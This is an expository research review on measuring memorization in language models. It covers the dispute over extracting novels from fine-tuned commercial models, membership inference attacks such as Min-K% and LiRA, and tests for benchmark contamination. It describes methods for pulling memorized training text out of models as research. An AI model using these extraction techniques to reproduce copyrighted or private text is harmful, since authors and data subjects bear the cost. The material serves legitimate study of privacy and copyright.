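Exact matching fails on differences that a reader would hardly notice. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* extracted passages of novels from commercial models, then searched for the longest ones in two web collections of about 4 trillion tokens each to test whether the models could have learned them from scattered web pages. An exact search missed roughly 90% of the very longest passages. When the search ignored capitalization and punctuation, many turned up, and only about 13% of the passages over 150 words were still missing. An exact search alone would have greatly exaggerated the evidence that the models had trained on complete books.

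Methods for finding near-copies are approximate, so they can find less copying than exact matching does, even though a rule that allows small changes should find at least as much. For *The Da Vinci Code*, allowing five edits raised the share of the book that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts. But at the far lower probabilities that still count as evidence of memorization, Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of 68.5% with exact matching and only 51.5% with edits allowed, because the beam search for near-copies misses many of them at such low probabilities.

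None of the five metrics, at any setting, would detect a novel retold scene by scene in new words. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, point out that European copyright law can also protect narrative structure, characters and other expressive choices. They use a second language model to judge how similar two texts are in features such as narrative voice and plot. The models they tested showed some stylistic similarity to a set of historical Dutch novels even before training on them, so these scores need a baseline just as word matching does. Scharrenberg and Sun add that legal experts have not yet established how the scores relate to infringement.

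### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In 2026 the minimum length of a match became the subject of a public dispute amid lawsuits. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first released in March, reports experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave it summaries of passages from 81 books excluded from the fine-tuning data, for a total of 243 combinations of book and model.

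In some tests, the further training used other books by the test book's author. In the rest, it used only novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other writers. If a model trained further on Murakami reproduces a page of Margaret Atwood, it must have learned that page in its original training.

The main metric, book memorization coverage (bmc@5), is the percentage of a book's words that a model reproduces in runs of five or more consecutive words. Each model generated 100 versions of every passage, and the researchers looked for runs that any version shared with the book, including parts of the book that the summary did not describe. They removed words that belonged to a five-word run in the prompt and pooled the remaining matches from all the versions. The highest scores were 85–90%. The average was 35% when the further training used the same author and 49% when it used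 Murakami. The paper also reports the longest passages that a model copied in a single output, the longest of which was more than 460 words.

To find out what caused the copying, the researchers varied the further training. Random pairs of authors and public-domain books led to about as much extraction as Murakami did, while synthetic stories led to much less. The researchers conclude that training on real literature restores access to text that the models had already memorized. Results from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, support this explanation. The base model's coverage reached 92%, with a copied passage of up to 2,680 words. The chat version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and further training raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

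#### Cooper's criticism

Cooper commented on a draft of the paper in March 2026. He published his criticism in September, after current and prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite the paper asked him about it. He accepts the passages of hundreds of words as genuine extraction and finds it very plausible that further training could reveal huge amounts of memorized text, but he objects to the coverage figures.

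A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words, and short phrases recur in any long book. Cooper gives the example of an invented novel that contains the phrase "two cups on the table" six times. If one of 30,000 outputs contains the phrase, all six places count as memorized. He found 24 combinations of book and model in which coverage was between 20% and 51% but no single output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was meant to expand.

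The prompts may also have supplied some of the matching words. A summary names the characters and gives the events in order, often in the book's own vocabulary. In another of Cooper's invented examples, a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk "to the marsh". A model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the book exactly. The eight words count as memorized because they share no run of five words with the summary, which would have excluded them.

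Cooper and colleagues showed that words supplied in the prompt can have a similar effect in practice. An automated search found a 22-token prompt that led Llama 2 13B to assign a typical probability of more than 0.9 per token to a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained, but the prompt contained several of the remark's key words.

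Cooper would run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training to see how much coverage comes from coincidence and from the prompts. Any coverage of those books would be a false positive. The paper had no such control, and Cooper argues that the experiment with synthetic stories is no substitute because it changes the further training but still tests books that the models had probably seen.

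In that experiment, training on synthetic stories raised GPT-4o's coverage of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%. The abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for the ICML machine learning conference nevertheless said that training on synthetic text yields "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that the same percentage can't count as close to nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main experiment. The longest passage that the model copied stayed at 18 words, so coverage can rise without a model copying longer passages.

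Cooper also doubts that the output could replace a book. The matching fragments are scattered through text about a hundred times as long as the book, and putting them in order requires a copy of the original. He estimates that generating the text cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

#### The revised paper

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, dated 6 November 2026, does not list Cooper's note in its references, but it contains analyses that bear on his objections and that his note does not discuss. The revision also drops the phrase "near-zero" from the abstract.

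One analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared each of 30 test books with three unrelated books and found average coverage of 0.9%. The average was 11.1% when they compared each book with the text that the models had generated for the unrelated books, probably because there is much more generated text and so more opportunities for chance matches. The researchers conclude that their scores, which average 35% and 49%, reflect genuine memorization because both chance figures are far lower.

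This is good evidence that common phrases do not explain most of the coverage. But 11.1% is nearly a third of the 35% average for the same 30 books, so chance matches are not negligible. The comparison also does not account for the effect of the prompts, because the models were expanding summaries of a different book, which contained none of the tested book's events and few, if any, of its names.

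Another analysis tested whether the summaries in the prompts were causing the long matches. For 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the researchers measured how much of the passage the summary gave away, for example by the share of the passage's names and other content words that it repeated. They compared this with the longest run of words that any of the 100 outputs had copied from the book. If the summaries were causing the long matches, more revealing summaries should have led to longer matches, but all the correlations were within 0.09 of zero.

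But Cooper had already ruled out the prompts as an explanation for the long passages. The correlations are much weaker evidence about short matches, which make up most of the coverage. In the revised paper's breakdown by length, runs of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the coverage in the tests with Murakami and 89.8% in those with the same author.

Coverage of the same books correlates at 0.90 or more between any two of the three models, which the researchers attribute to shared training data. The correlation alone does not show this, because all three models also received the same summaries, and words supplied by the prompt would tend to produce matches in the same places.

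The evidence therefore supports the paper's claim that further training can make commercial models reproduce long passages from books they memorized earlier, but it does not show that the 85–90% figure is the share of a book that a model has memorized. Two more results would help show how much of that figure is memorization: coverage counting only matches of at least about 37 words, which the same formula can calculate, and coverage of novels published after the models were trained.

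### Completing text that is not in the training data

The *Whack-a-Mole* dispute concerns matches that may be too short. Another dispute asks whether even an exact, fairly long match shows that the text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing text and training again. (The lead authors of the two papers are different people named Liu.)

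Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for 50-token sequences whose second half each model could reproduce exactly when given the first. The model with 1.6 billion weights did this for about 152,000 sequences. The researchers deleted these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. When they had deleted only exact copies, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the sequences.

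The result depends on what counts as being in the training data. Liu and colleagues use n-gram membership: a sequence is a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any training document. With n = 50, only an exact copy of the whole sequence counts. With n = 5, they deleted every stretch of training text that shared any run of five tokens with a target sequence, and the model trained on the remaining text still reproduced about 1% of the targets.

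Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences that the new models could still complete, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. After the stricter deletions, more of the remaining sequences were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no creative completions, meaning ones with neither a similar source nor a recognizable pattern.

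The deletions may have had less effect than the fall from 100% to 40% suggests. The researchers had selected sequences that the original model could complete, so its score was 100% by design. A second training run would probably miss some of those sequences even if nothing had been deleted. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion test on a model with about a billion weights. In the model trained without deletions, the share of selected sequences that it could complete was highest at the checkpoint used to select them.

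Liu and colleagues then tried to create such cases. They took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data and made many altered copies, for example by replacing tokens at random positions or changing the case of letters, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief further training on these copies alone, several models could complete the original text almost perfectly. Even a model with half a billion weights succeeded when each copy was missing half of the original tokens, because different copies were missing different ones.

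Ordinary training data can have the same effect by accident. The Apertus models were trained with a safeguard that skips some tokens so that the model never learns a complete passage. *Apertus* reports that this safeguard can fail when the data contains slightly different versions of a text. The surrounding text determines which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from one version the tokens it skipped in another.

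In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that such results do not make extraction unreliable as evidence. They reason that a near-duplicate gives the model the same content, so the text is, for practical purposes, a member of the training data. If the experiment leaves near-duplicates in the training data, an exact completion may well be memorization, especially for famous passages such as the US Constitution. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against another that researchers have checked against comparable unseen text.

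The two sides disagree more about the definition of membership than about the facts. Liu and colleagues themselves reported the near-duplicates, and they present their result mainly as a flaw in defining membership by n-gram overlap. The computer scientist Percy Liang is an author of both papers. If near-duplicates count as members, most of the 40% is probably no longer puzzling, and long, unpredictable completions are still strong evidence that a model trained on the text or a close variant.

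The constructed examples are harder to dismiss, because a typical tolerance for near-duplicates is five edits in 50 tokens, and a copy with half of its tokens replaced is far outside it. The original text therefore still counts as a non-member, even though the model learned its wording from the altered copies combined. A developer could report no overlap between a benchmark and the training data, under either an n-gram rule or a small edit tolerance, even though the model can recite the benchmark.

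## Membership inference: telling from a model's scores what it was trained on

Extraction can't detect a text that a model trained on but never reproduces. Membership inference instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Researchers call these methods attacks because just learning that someone's record is in a medical dataset, for example, can breach their privacy. Each attack turns the probabilities into a score and flags texts that pass a threshold. Stronger attacks better account for texts that would be easy for any model to predict.

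### From a loss threshold to reference models

The simplest attack flags every text whose loss is below a chosen value as training data, but stock phrases and boilerplate have low loss even in models that never trained on them. An early correction compares the loss with the text's compressed size under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, because predictable text also tends to compress well.

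Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed using only the least probable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that training on the text removes most of these. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log probability of those tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

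The sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of tokens in that group. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and chose 20.

The earlier example, "thank you very much", has only four tokens, so k is set to 50 to keep the two with the lowest probabilities. Those probabilities were 0.90 and 0.95 in the model that trained on the novel, and 0.02 and 0.30 in the one that did not, which gives scores of −0.08 and −2.56. The gap is about twice the gap in ordinary loss because Min-K% leaves out "you" and "much", which both models predict well.

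Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), also considers the alternatives to each token. It takes the log probability of the actual token, subtracts the mean log probability μ that the model's own predictions would have at that position, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

token score = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ

It then averages the lowest k% of these token scores. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.2 at two different positions. At the first, eight other tokens have 0.1 each, so the actual token is the most likely and scores +2. At the second, one other token has 0.8, and the actual token scores −2. Min-K% would give both positions the same score. The method is based on the idea that training tends to make the actual token more probable than its alternatives, even where the text is hard to predict.

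All these attacks examine only the model under suspicion. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates how that model would have behaved with and without the text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Applied to a language model, it works as follows:

1. Assemble a pool of texts that resembles the target model's training data and includes the texts to be tested.
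2. Draw a random half of the pool and train a reference model on it, with the target's architecture and settings. Repeat many times, so that each text is in the training data of about half the reference models.
3. For each tested text, compute the loss under every reference model. Separate the losses of models that trained on the text ("in") from the rest ("out").
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group.
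5. Compute the target model's loss on the text and compare how well the two distributions explain it:

Λ = p(loss | in) / p(loss | out)

Suppose the "in" losses average 2.0 and the "out" losses 2.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.0, the ratio is e², or about 7.4 in favour of membership. For a stock phrase, both groups might average 0.1. The ratio would then be close to 1, so the low loss would be almost no evidence of membership.

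This correction takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at the largest scale so far in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using 128 reference models for each attack. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls the need to retrain models the main obstacle to routine privacy audits with such attacks.

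RMIA, a related method, needs less compute and can work with one or two reference models. It measures how much the target model has raised a text's probability relative to the reference models, both for the tested text and for each text in a comparison pool. The score is the share of the pool with a smaller increase than the tested text. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) replaces this count with a continuous average, which needs a smaller pool and works better in the paper's tests.

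Researchers disagree about whether LiRA or RMIA is the stronger attack. Hayes and colleagues chose LiRA because it outperformed RMIA on their models. Tao and Shokri reply that the comparison used a version of RMIA that differs from the original. They find that the two attacks perform about equally well with many reference models and that RMIA performs better with few.

| Attack | What the tester needs | Computing power |
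|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Probabilities of the text's own tokens | One pass of the text through the model |
| Min-K% | The same | One pass |
| Min-K%++ | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position | One pass |
| RMIA | The text's loss, a comparison pool, and data and settings like the target's | Training at least one or two reference models |
| LiRA | The text's loss, and data and settings like the target's | Training tens or hundreds of reference models |

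Few outsiders can meet even the lighter requirements when testing a commercial model. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that closed models such as GPT-3 do not give the full distribution that Min-K%++ requires.

### Why AUC can mislead

An attack with an AUC near 0.5 can still identify a few members reliably, as the results for single-copy sequences showed. Conversely, an attack that beats guessing on average can fail on the examples it ranks as most likely to be members. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, a loss-threshold attack was right about 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the likeliest members, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members at all. The attack was good at recognizing non-members,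 and it classified all of the 1% of images with the highest loss correctly. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting power, which most papers call the true-positive rate, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

As in the search for copies in a model's output, the share of flags that are right depends on what share of the tested texts are members. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are members, using a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 50 members and 90 non-members, so only 36% of the flags are right, even though members are five times as likely as non-members to be flagged. If half of the texts were members, the same test would flag 250 members and 50 non-members, and 83% of the flags would be right. With the original mix, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping the same true-positive rate would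 leave 50 correct flags and nine wrong ones.

Experiments often use an even mix of members and non-members, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be when members are rare. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines the attack with a more realistic share of members and thresholds set from the reference models. For models that generalize well, the share of flags that are correct falls far below the near-perfect level seen before. LiRA's scores still rank texts usefully, but the ranking is least stable at the very top, where an accuser would look.

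### Benchmarks that a word count could beat

To measure any of these rates, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues built a widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, from Wikipedia pages about events. The members were 394 pages from before 2017, and the non-members were 394 pages created from 2023 onwards, after the tested models had finished training. On WikiMIA, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

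The dates guarantee that the non-members are unseen, but they also make the two groups different. A page that mentions February 2023 can't be from before 2017, so a reader can tell it is a non-member without using the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained simple classifiers on the texts, with no access to the model under attack. One that counted words caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

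A high score on WikiMIA is therefore weak evidence of memorization, but researchers still report such scores. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on a model's attention patterns, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. This requires full access to the model. They report an AUC of up to 0.996 on WikiMIA with Llama 2 13B. A classifier trained on WikiMIA could learn to recognize when a text was written instead of whether the model was trained on it, and the AUC does not distinguish the two.

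Even when both groups come from one source, the held-out texts can share much of their wording with the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on the Pythia models using the training and held-out portions of the Pile, the corpus behind those models. Most attacks did little better than guessing. But in the Wikipedia and research-paper sections, an average of over 30% of the seven-word runs in a held-out text also occurred in the training data.

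Removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data creates a new difference between members and non-members, because text that appears in many places disappears from the non-members but stays among the members. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Matthieu Meeus and others in which a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of the filtered sets. They conclude that a developer should remove duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it at random, which is impossible once the model has been trained.

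### What the attacks achieve on fairer tests

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem for models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data. They compared texts that come just before a checkpoint, which the model has trained on (members), with texts that come just after it, which the model has not yet seen (non-members). Because the order is random, the two groups differ only by chance. They used a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of the first pass through the data. Word-counting and similar classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected when the groups match.

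The six real attacks did no better. Across five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, their AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the highest power was 2.5%, on the smallest model. The standard errors were about 0.013, so an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 could have gone undetected. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks may work on particular kinds of data, such as code.

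Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found such a case with *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark for the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible, and discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data. A word-counting classifier again did no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, and they included the old zlib correction, which needs no training examples. Plain loss scored 0.65 and Min-K% 0.66. Min-K%++ scored only 0.56, although it had clearly beaten Min-K% on WikiMIA.

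These averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. For the more effective attacks, the AUC was about 0.88 on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 0.90 on worked solutions to them. It was 0.62 on ordinary web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. Mathematical content alone does not explain the gap, because posts from a mathematics forum scored only 0.61. The number of copies does not explain it either, since the web pages appeared nine times in the training data on average and the worked solutions little more than once. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for finding leaked test questions than for finding news articles or research papers.

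Shi, Xiang and colleagues also measured how a poor comparison group distorts results, by replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones in seven of the nine kinds of data. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered the zlib method's by 0.31. A mismatch between the groups can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

None of these tests included LiRA, which takes too much compute to use on large models. To find out how well a stronger attack could work, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They assigned web texts to the training sets at random, so members and non-members had the same distribution. When each model made one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The largest model was among the hardest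 to attack, with an AUC of 0.553.

Repeating the training data made the attack more successful. Training a model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The attack reached 0.797 on a larger model trained for ten passes over the full dataset. But the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates did not rise, and at some thresholds it fell, so the attack's most confident membership claims were no more reliable.

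Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly as members of one model's training data, 287 were not members. Half of all the texts in the pool were members. If only one in ten had been, the same true and false positive rates would have made about 22% of the flags correct. Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. Many members had close to an even chance of a correct verdict, and training with a different random seed could reverse it. Longer texts and those that came late in training were easier to detect. None of the 713 correctly flagged members had a meaningful probability of extraction, so detecting a text did not mean that it could be extracted.

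A high score for a whole document may also be weak evidence that the model has memorized the private details in it, such as a phone number. Tao and Shokri computed scores for individual tokens in documents that contained invented personal details. In the two documents with the highest overall scores, most of the strongly memorized tokens were not the private ones.

### Why a score cannot prove an accusation

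Researchers can find an attack's false-positive rate in a laboratory by training models without the text, but an author who suspects a commercial developer of using their work can't do this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the false-positive rate therefore can't be established after the fact, however good the attack.

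They begin by stating what an innocent model would be. Imagine that the developer collected a training set containing the text x and then removed x before training. The false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained on the remaining data would still fail the test:

FPR = P(the test flags x | the model trained without x)

The probability of a false accusation is defined for one fixed text, across the many models that might have resulted from training without it. Accusers have only one model, so they usually run the test on other texts that the model can't have been trained on and count the false alarms. That measures a different probability, the false alarm rate across texts for one model. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of the models not trained on the disputed text assign it a loss of 0 and the other half assign it a loss of 1, while every other unseen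 text always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would raise no false alarms on the other texts, but it would wrongly accuse the developer for half of those models.

Real comparison texts are usually flawed because they come from a later period. Shi and colleagues applied Min-K% to GPT-3 and set the threshold with 50 books that a related model had memorized and 50 first published in 2023. They tested 100 older books from the Books3 collection. For nearly 90 of them, the attack flagged more than half of the sampled passages. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but the threshold may also separate older books from new ones. The experiment gives no false-positive rate for older books that GPT-3 never saw.

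Choosing texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date makes the groups more alike. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts published near that date. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable, and developers may have collected some sources long before them. If a developer gathered research papers in 2022 and announced a cutoff of February 2023, no paper from early 2023 would be in the training data, and the test would detect no training even if the model had trained on all the older papers.

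In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag unseen examples as training data when they closely resemble a training example. They suggested that a developer being sued could demonstrate this in court and argue that the model had learned from similar text rather than the plaintiff's.

Despite this argument, the scores contain some information, since LiRA separates members from non-members better than chance. A score may be a good reason to investigate further. But it would be convincing as proof only with a reliable error rate for the particular accusation, which nobody can provide.

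### Pooling many documents

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once to compensate for the weakness of individual scores. The owner of a newspaper archive, for example, scores many published articles and many comparable ones that the developer could not have obtained. The owner then uses a statistical test to check whether the published articles score higher on average.

Suppose training on a document raises its score by a tenth of the standard deviation between documents. For single documents, this gives an AUC of only 0.53. But if the owner averages the scores of 5,000 published and 5,000 unpublished documents, the difference between the averages is five times its standard error, provided the documents are independent. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) apply this idea by combining paragraph scores into scores for documents and collections.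 They conclude that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester presents multiple documents together. A positive result then supports a claim about the collection but does not identify which documents were in the training data.

Pooling also amplifies any other difference between the groups. If the published articles scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher because editors had polished them, the result would be equally significant, and collecting more documents would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

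Pratyush Maini and others, who developed dataset inference for language models, suggested comparing published texts with their writers' unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that finished texts differ from drafts, and that publication changes the rest of the web. They suppose that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the novels would still give the published version a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. Counting near-duplicates as members does not solve this, since a review is not a near-duplicate of the book.

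### The exceptions

Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference when researchers control the training, as in audits of a privacy defence where they can train models with and without chosen records. They also accept it as a filter in extraction attacks like the one on GPT-2, where a false positive wastes some time but doesn't lead to anyone being wrongly accused.

To prove that an outside developer trained on a text, they accept either random strings or watermarks that the rightholder planted before publication, or extraction of long passages from the model. They treat extraction as a membership test whose false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, if the outputs are about equally likely. With 1,000 prompts and 10^15 plausible outputs, the rate would be about one in 10^12. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly for real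 prose, but for a long and unpredictable passage the number is so large that a very rough estimate is enough.

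## Contamination detection: testing whether a model has seen a benchmark

A benchmark is a collection of texts, so testing whether a model has seen it means testing whether those texts were in the model's training data. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, survey membership inference and contamination detection as a single problem. They use membership inference for one text and contamination for a whole dataset, which they count as exposed if at least one of its items was in the training data. They also define an exposure score, the share of a dataset's items that were in the training data. If five of a benchmark's 500 questions leaked, the benchmark is exposed, with a score of 0.01.

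Developers can search their own training data for test questions, but outsiders usually have only the model. Most of the tests available to either group are forms of text overlap, extraction or membership inference.

| Test | What the tester examines | Relation to the other tests of memorization |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram search | The training data | Text overlap between the training data and the test set |
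| Order test | The probability of the test file in its published order and in shuffled orders | Membership inference for a whole file, with a new kind of control |
| Partial-prompt test | The model's completion of a question | Discoverable extraction |
| Activation probe | Numbers the model computes internally | Membership inference with a different score |
| Solution recall | The model's replies to prompts about a task's reference solution | Extraction, with a second model writing the prompts |

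### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for n-grams that the benchmark and the training data share. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open training corpus, describes a typical procedure:

1. Convert the benchmark to lower case and drop very common words.
2. List every run of 13 tokens in the test questions.
3. Discard runs that are boilerplate or exam instructions, and runs that also occur in the practice questions that come with the benchmark.
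4. Scan the corpus for the remaining runs.

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of the training data for runs of eight tokens that also appear in any of 208 benchmarks. The program extends each match as far as possible, gives rare runs more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short questions. The developers removed the matching documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any part of the data. Even this small share could include many benchmark questions, because a single document can contain an entire benchmark.

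Short test questions are hard to search for in a training corpus because a few ordinary words may match many unrelated documents. When Wei and colleagues prepared the Hubble corpus, they deleted documents that matched their longer inserted texts. Doing the same for test questions, which were usually very short, would have removed too much of the corpus, so they instead dropped any question that already appeared there word for word. That works in an experiment, but a developer who wants a score on the full benchmark can't drop questions.

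A more serious weakness is that the search misses rewording. For example, a benchmark might ask, "A baker sells 14 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does the baker sell in total?" A web page might reword this as, "On Monday a bakery sold 14 loaves, and on Tuesday it sold double that number. What were its sales over the two days?" The answer is the same, but the two versions share no run of words longer than two, and a translation might share none.

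*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that seven leading developers named only text-matching detection methods in their model releases. The paper lists n-gram lengths from 10 to 20. Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check based on meaning but gives no details.

One way to look for paraphrases is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes such a search alongside an 8-gram search. The embedding search keeps pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 and leaves closer pairs to exact matching. A pair in that range may be two different questions on the same subject, so these matches need a further check.

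A developer can search a document for test questions before translating it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus in 36 languages, did this with the English documents for a training experiment, but not for the corpus it released. Anyone who trains on the released translations and searches them for English test questions could miss questions that appear in translation.

### The order test

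Without the training data, a tester has to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the benchmark's questions. Benchmark designers usually publish their questions in one file, often in an arbitrary order. A model that has never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. Training on the file can raise the probability of that order, because the model learns which question follows which.

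The basic test works as follows:

1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log probability of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions m times and compute the log probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the published one. Call this number k.
4. Compute the p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose a tester makes 99 shuffles and none scores as high as the published order. Then p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles had scored at least as high, p would be 5/100 = 0.05. For a model that never trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it comes first one time in 100. A tester who checked 100 benchmarks that the model never trained on would expect about one of them to give p = 0.01, so this result does not mean that the model is 99% likely to be contaminated.

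With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, even if the model assigns the published order a much higher probability than any shuffled order. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles, and the model has to process the whole benchmark for each. Oren and colleagues also describe a version of the test that divides the benchmark into pieces, takes less computing and detects contamination more often.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of models in many languages, applied the test to models with about 7 billion weights at a threshold of 0.001. It reported contamination in all except the base version of Google's Gemma. The instruction-tuned version failed the test on some datasets, which suggests that those files entered its training data during further training.

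The shuffled versions are an unusually good control because they contain the same questions as the original, so a difference in topic, date or difficulty can't produce a false positive. Such differences can produce one when a membership inference attack compares older texts with newer ones. But the published order must be arbitrary. If the designers grouped the questions by subject, that order may be more predictable even to a model that hasn't seen the benchmark.

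The test also misses questions that reached the model as paraphrases, in another format or one at a time, because it detects only training on the file itself (Braun 2026, *Excess Separability*). For example, a forum post about question 212 doesn't help a model predict question 213. A developer who shuffles the questions before training would also avoid detection. A positive result shows that the model trained on at least part of the file in order, but not which questions leaked.

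Designers can add a canary, a unique random string, to every copy of a benchmark before releasing it. If a model later reproduces the string, it almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. Zhang and colleagues accept similar planted strings as proof of membership. The test can't detect training on copies of the questions that lack the string, and Braun points out that several widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, have no canary.

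### Completing a question from its first part

Partial-prompt tests apply discoverable extraction to benchmark questions. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and others gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, but for almost none of the problems published after its training.

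*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) measured how often such tests are wrong, using seven open models from four families, each with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Anand cut the MATH-500 problems after 40%, 60% or 80% of their words and had each model continue with greedy decoding. The test flagged a problem if the continuation had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 against the real ending. Anand also recorded exact matches.

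To find the false-positive rate, Anand ran the same test on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models. Three of the models could have trained on the 2025 problems, so the study also gives some results for 2026 alone.

The table shows results for the larger model in each family, using a 60% prefix. The third column counts only flags for problems that models from the other families typically failed to complete (median ROUGE-L below 0.5).

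| Model | MATH-500 problems flagged | Flagged, and other families failed | Exact matches | AIME problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

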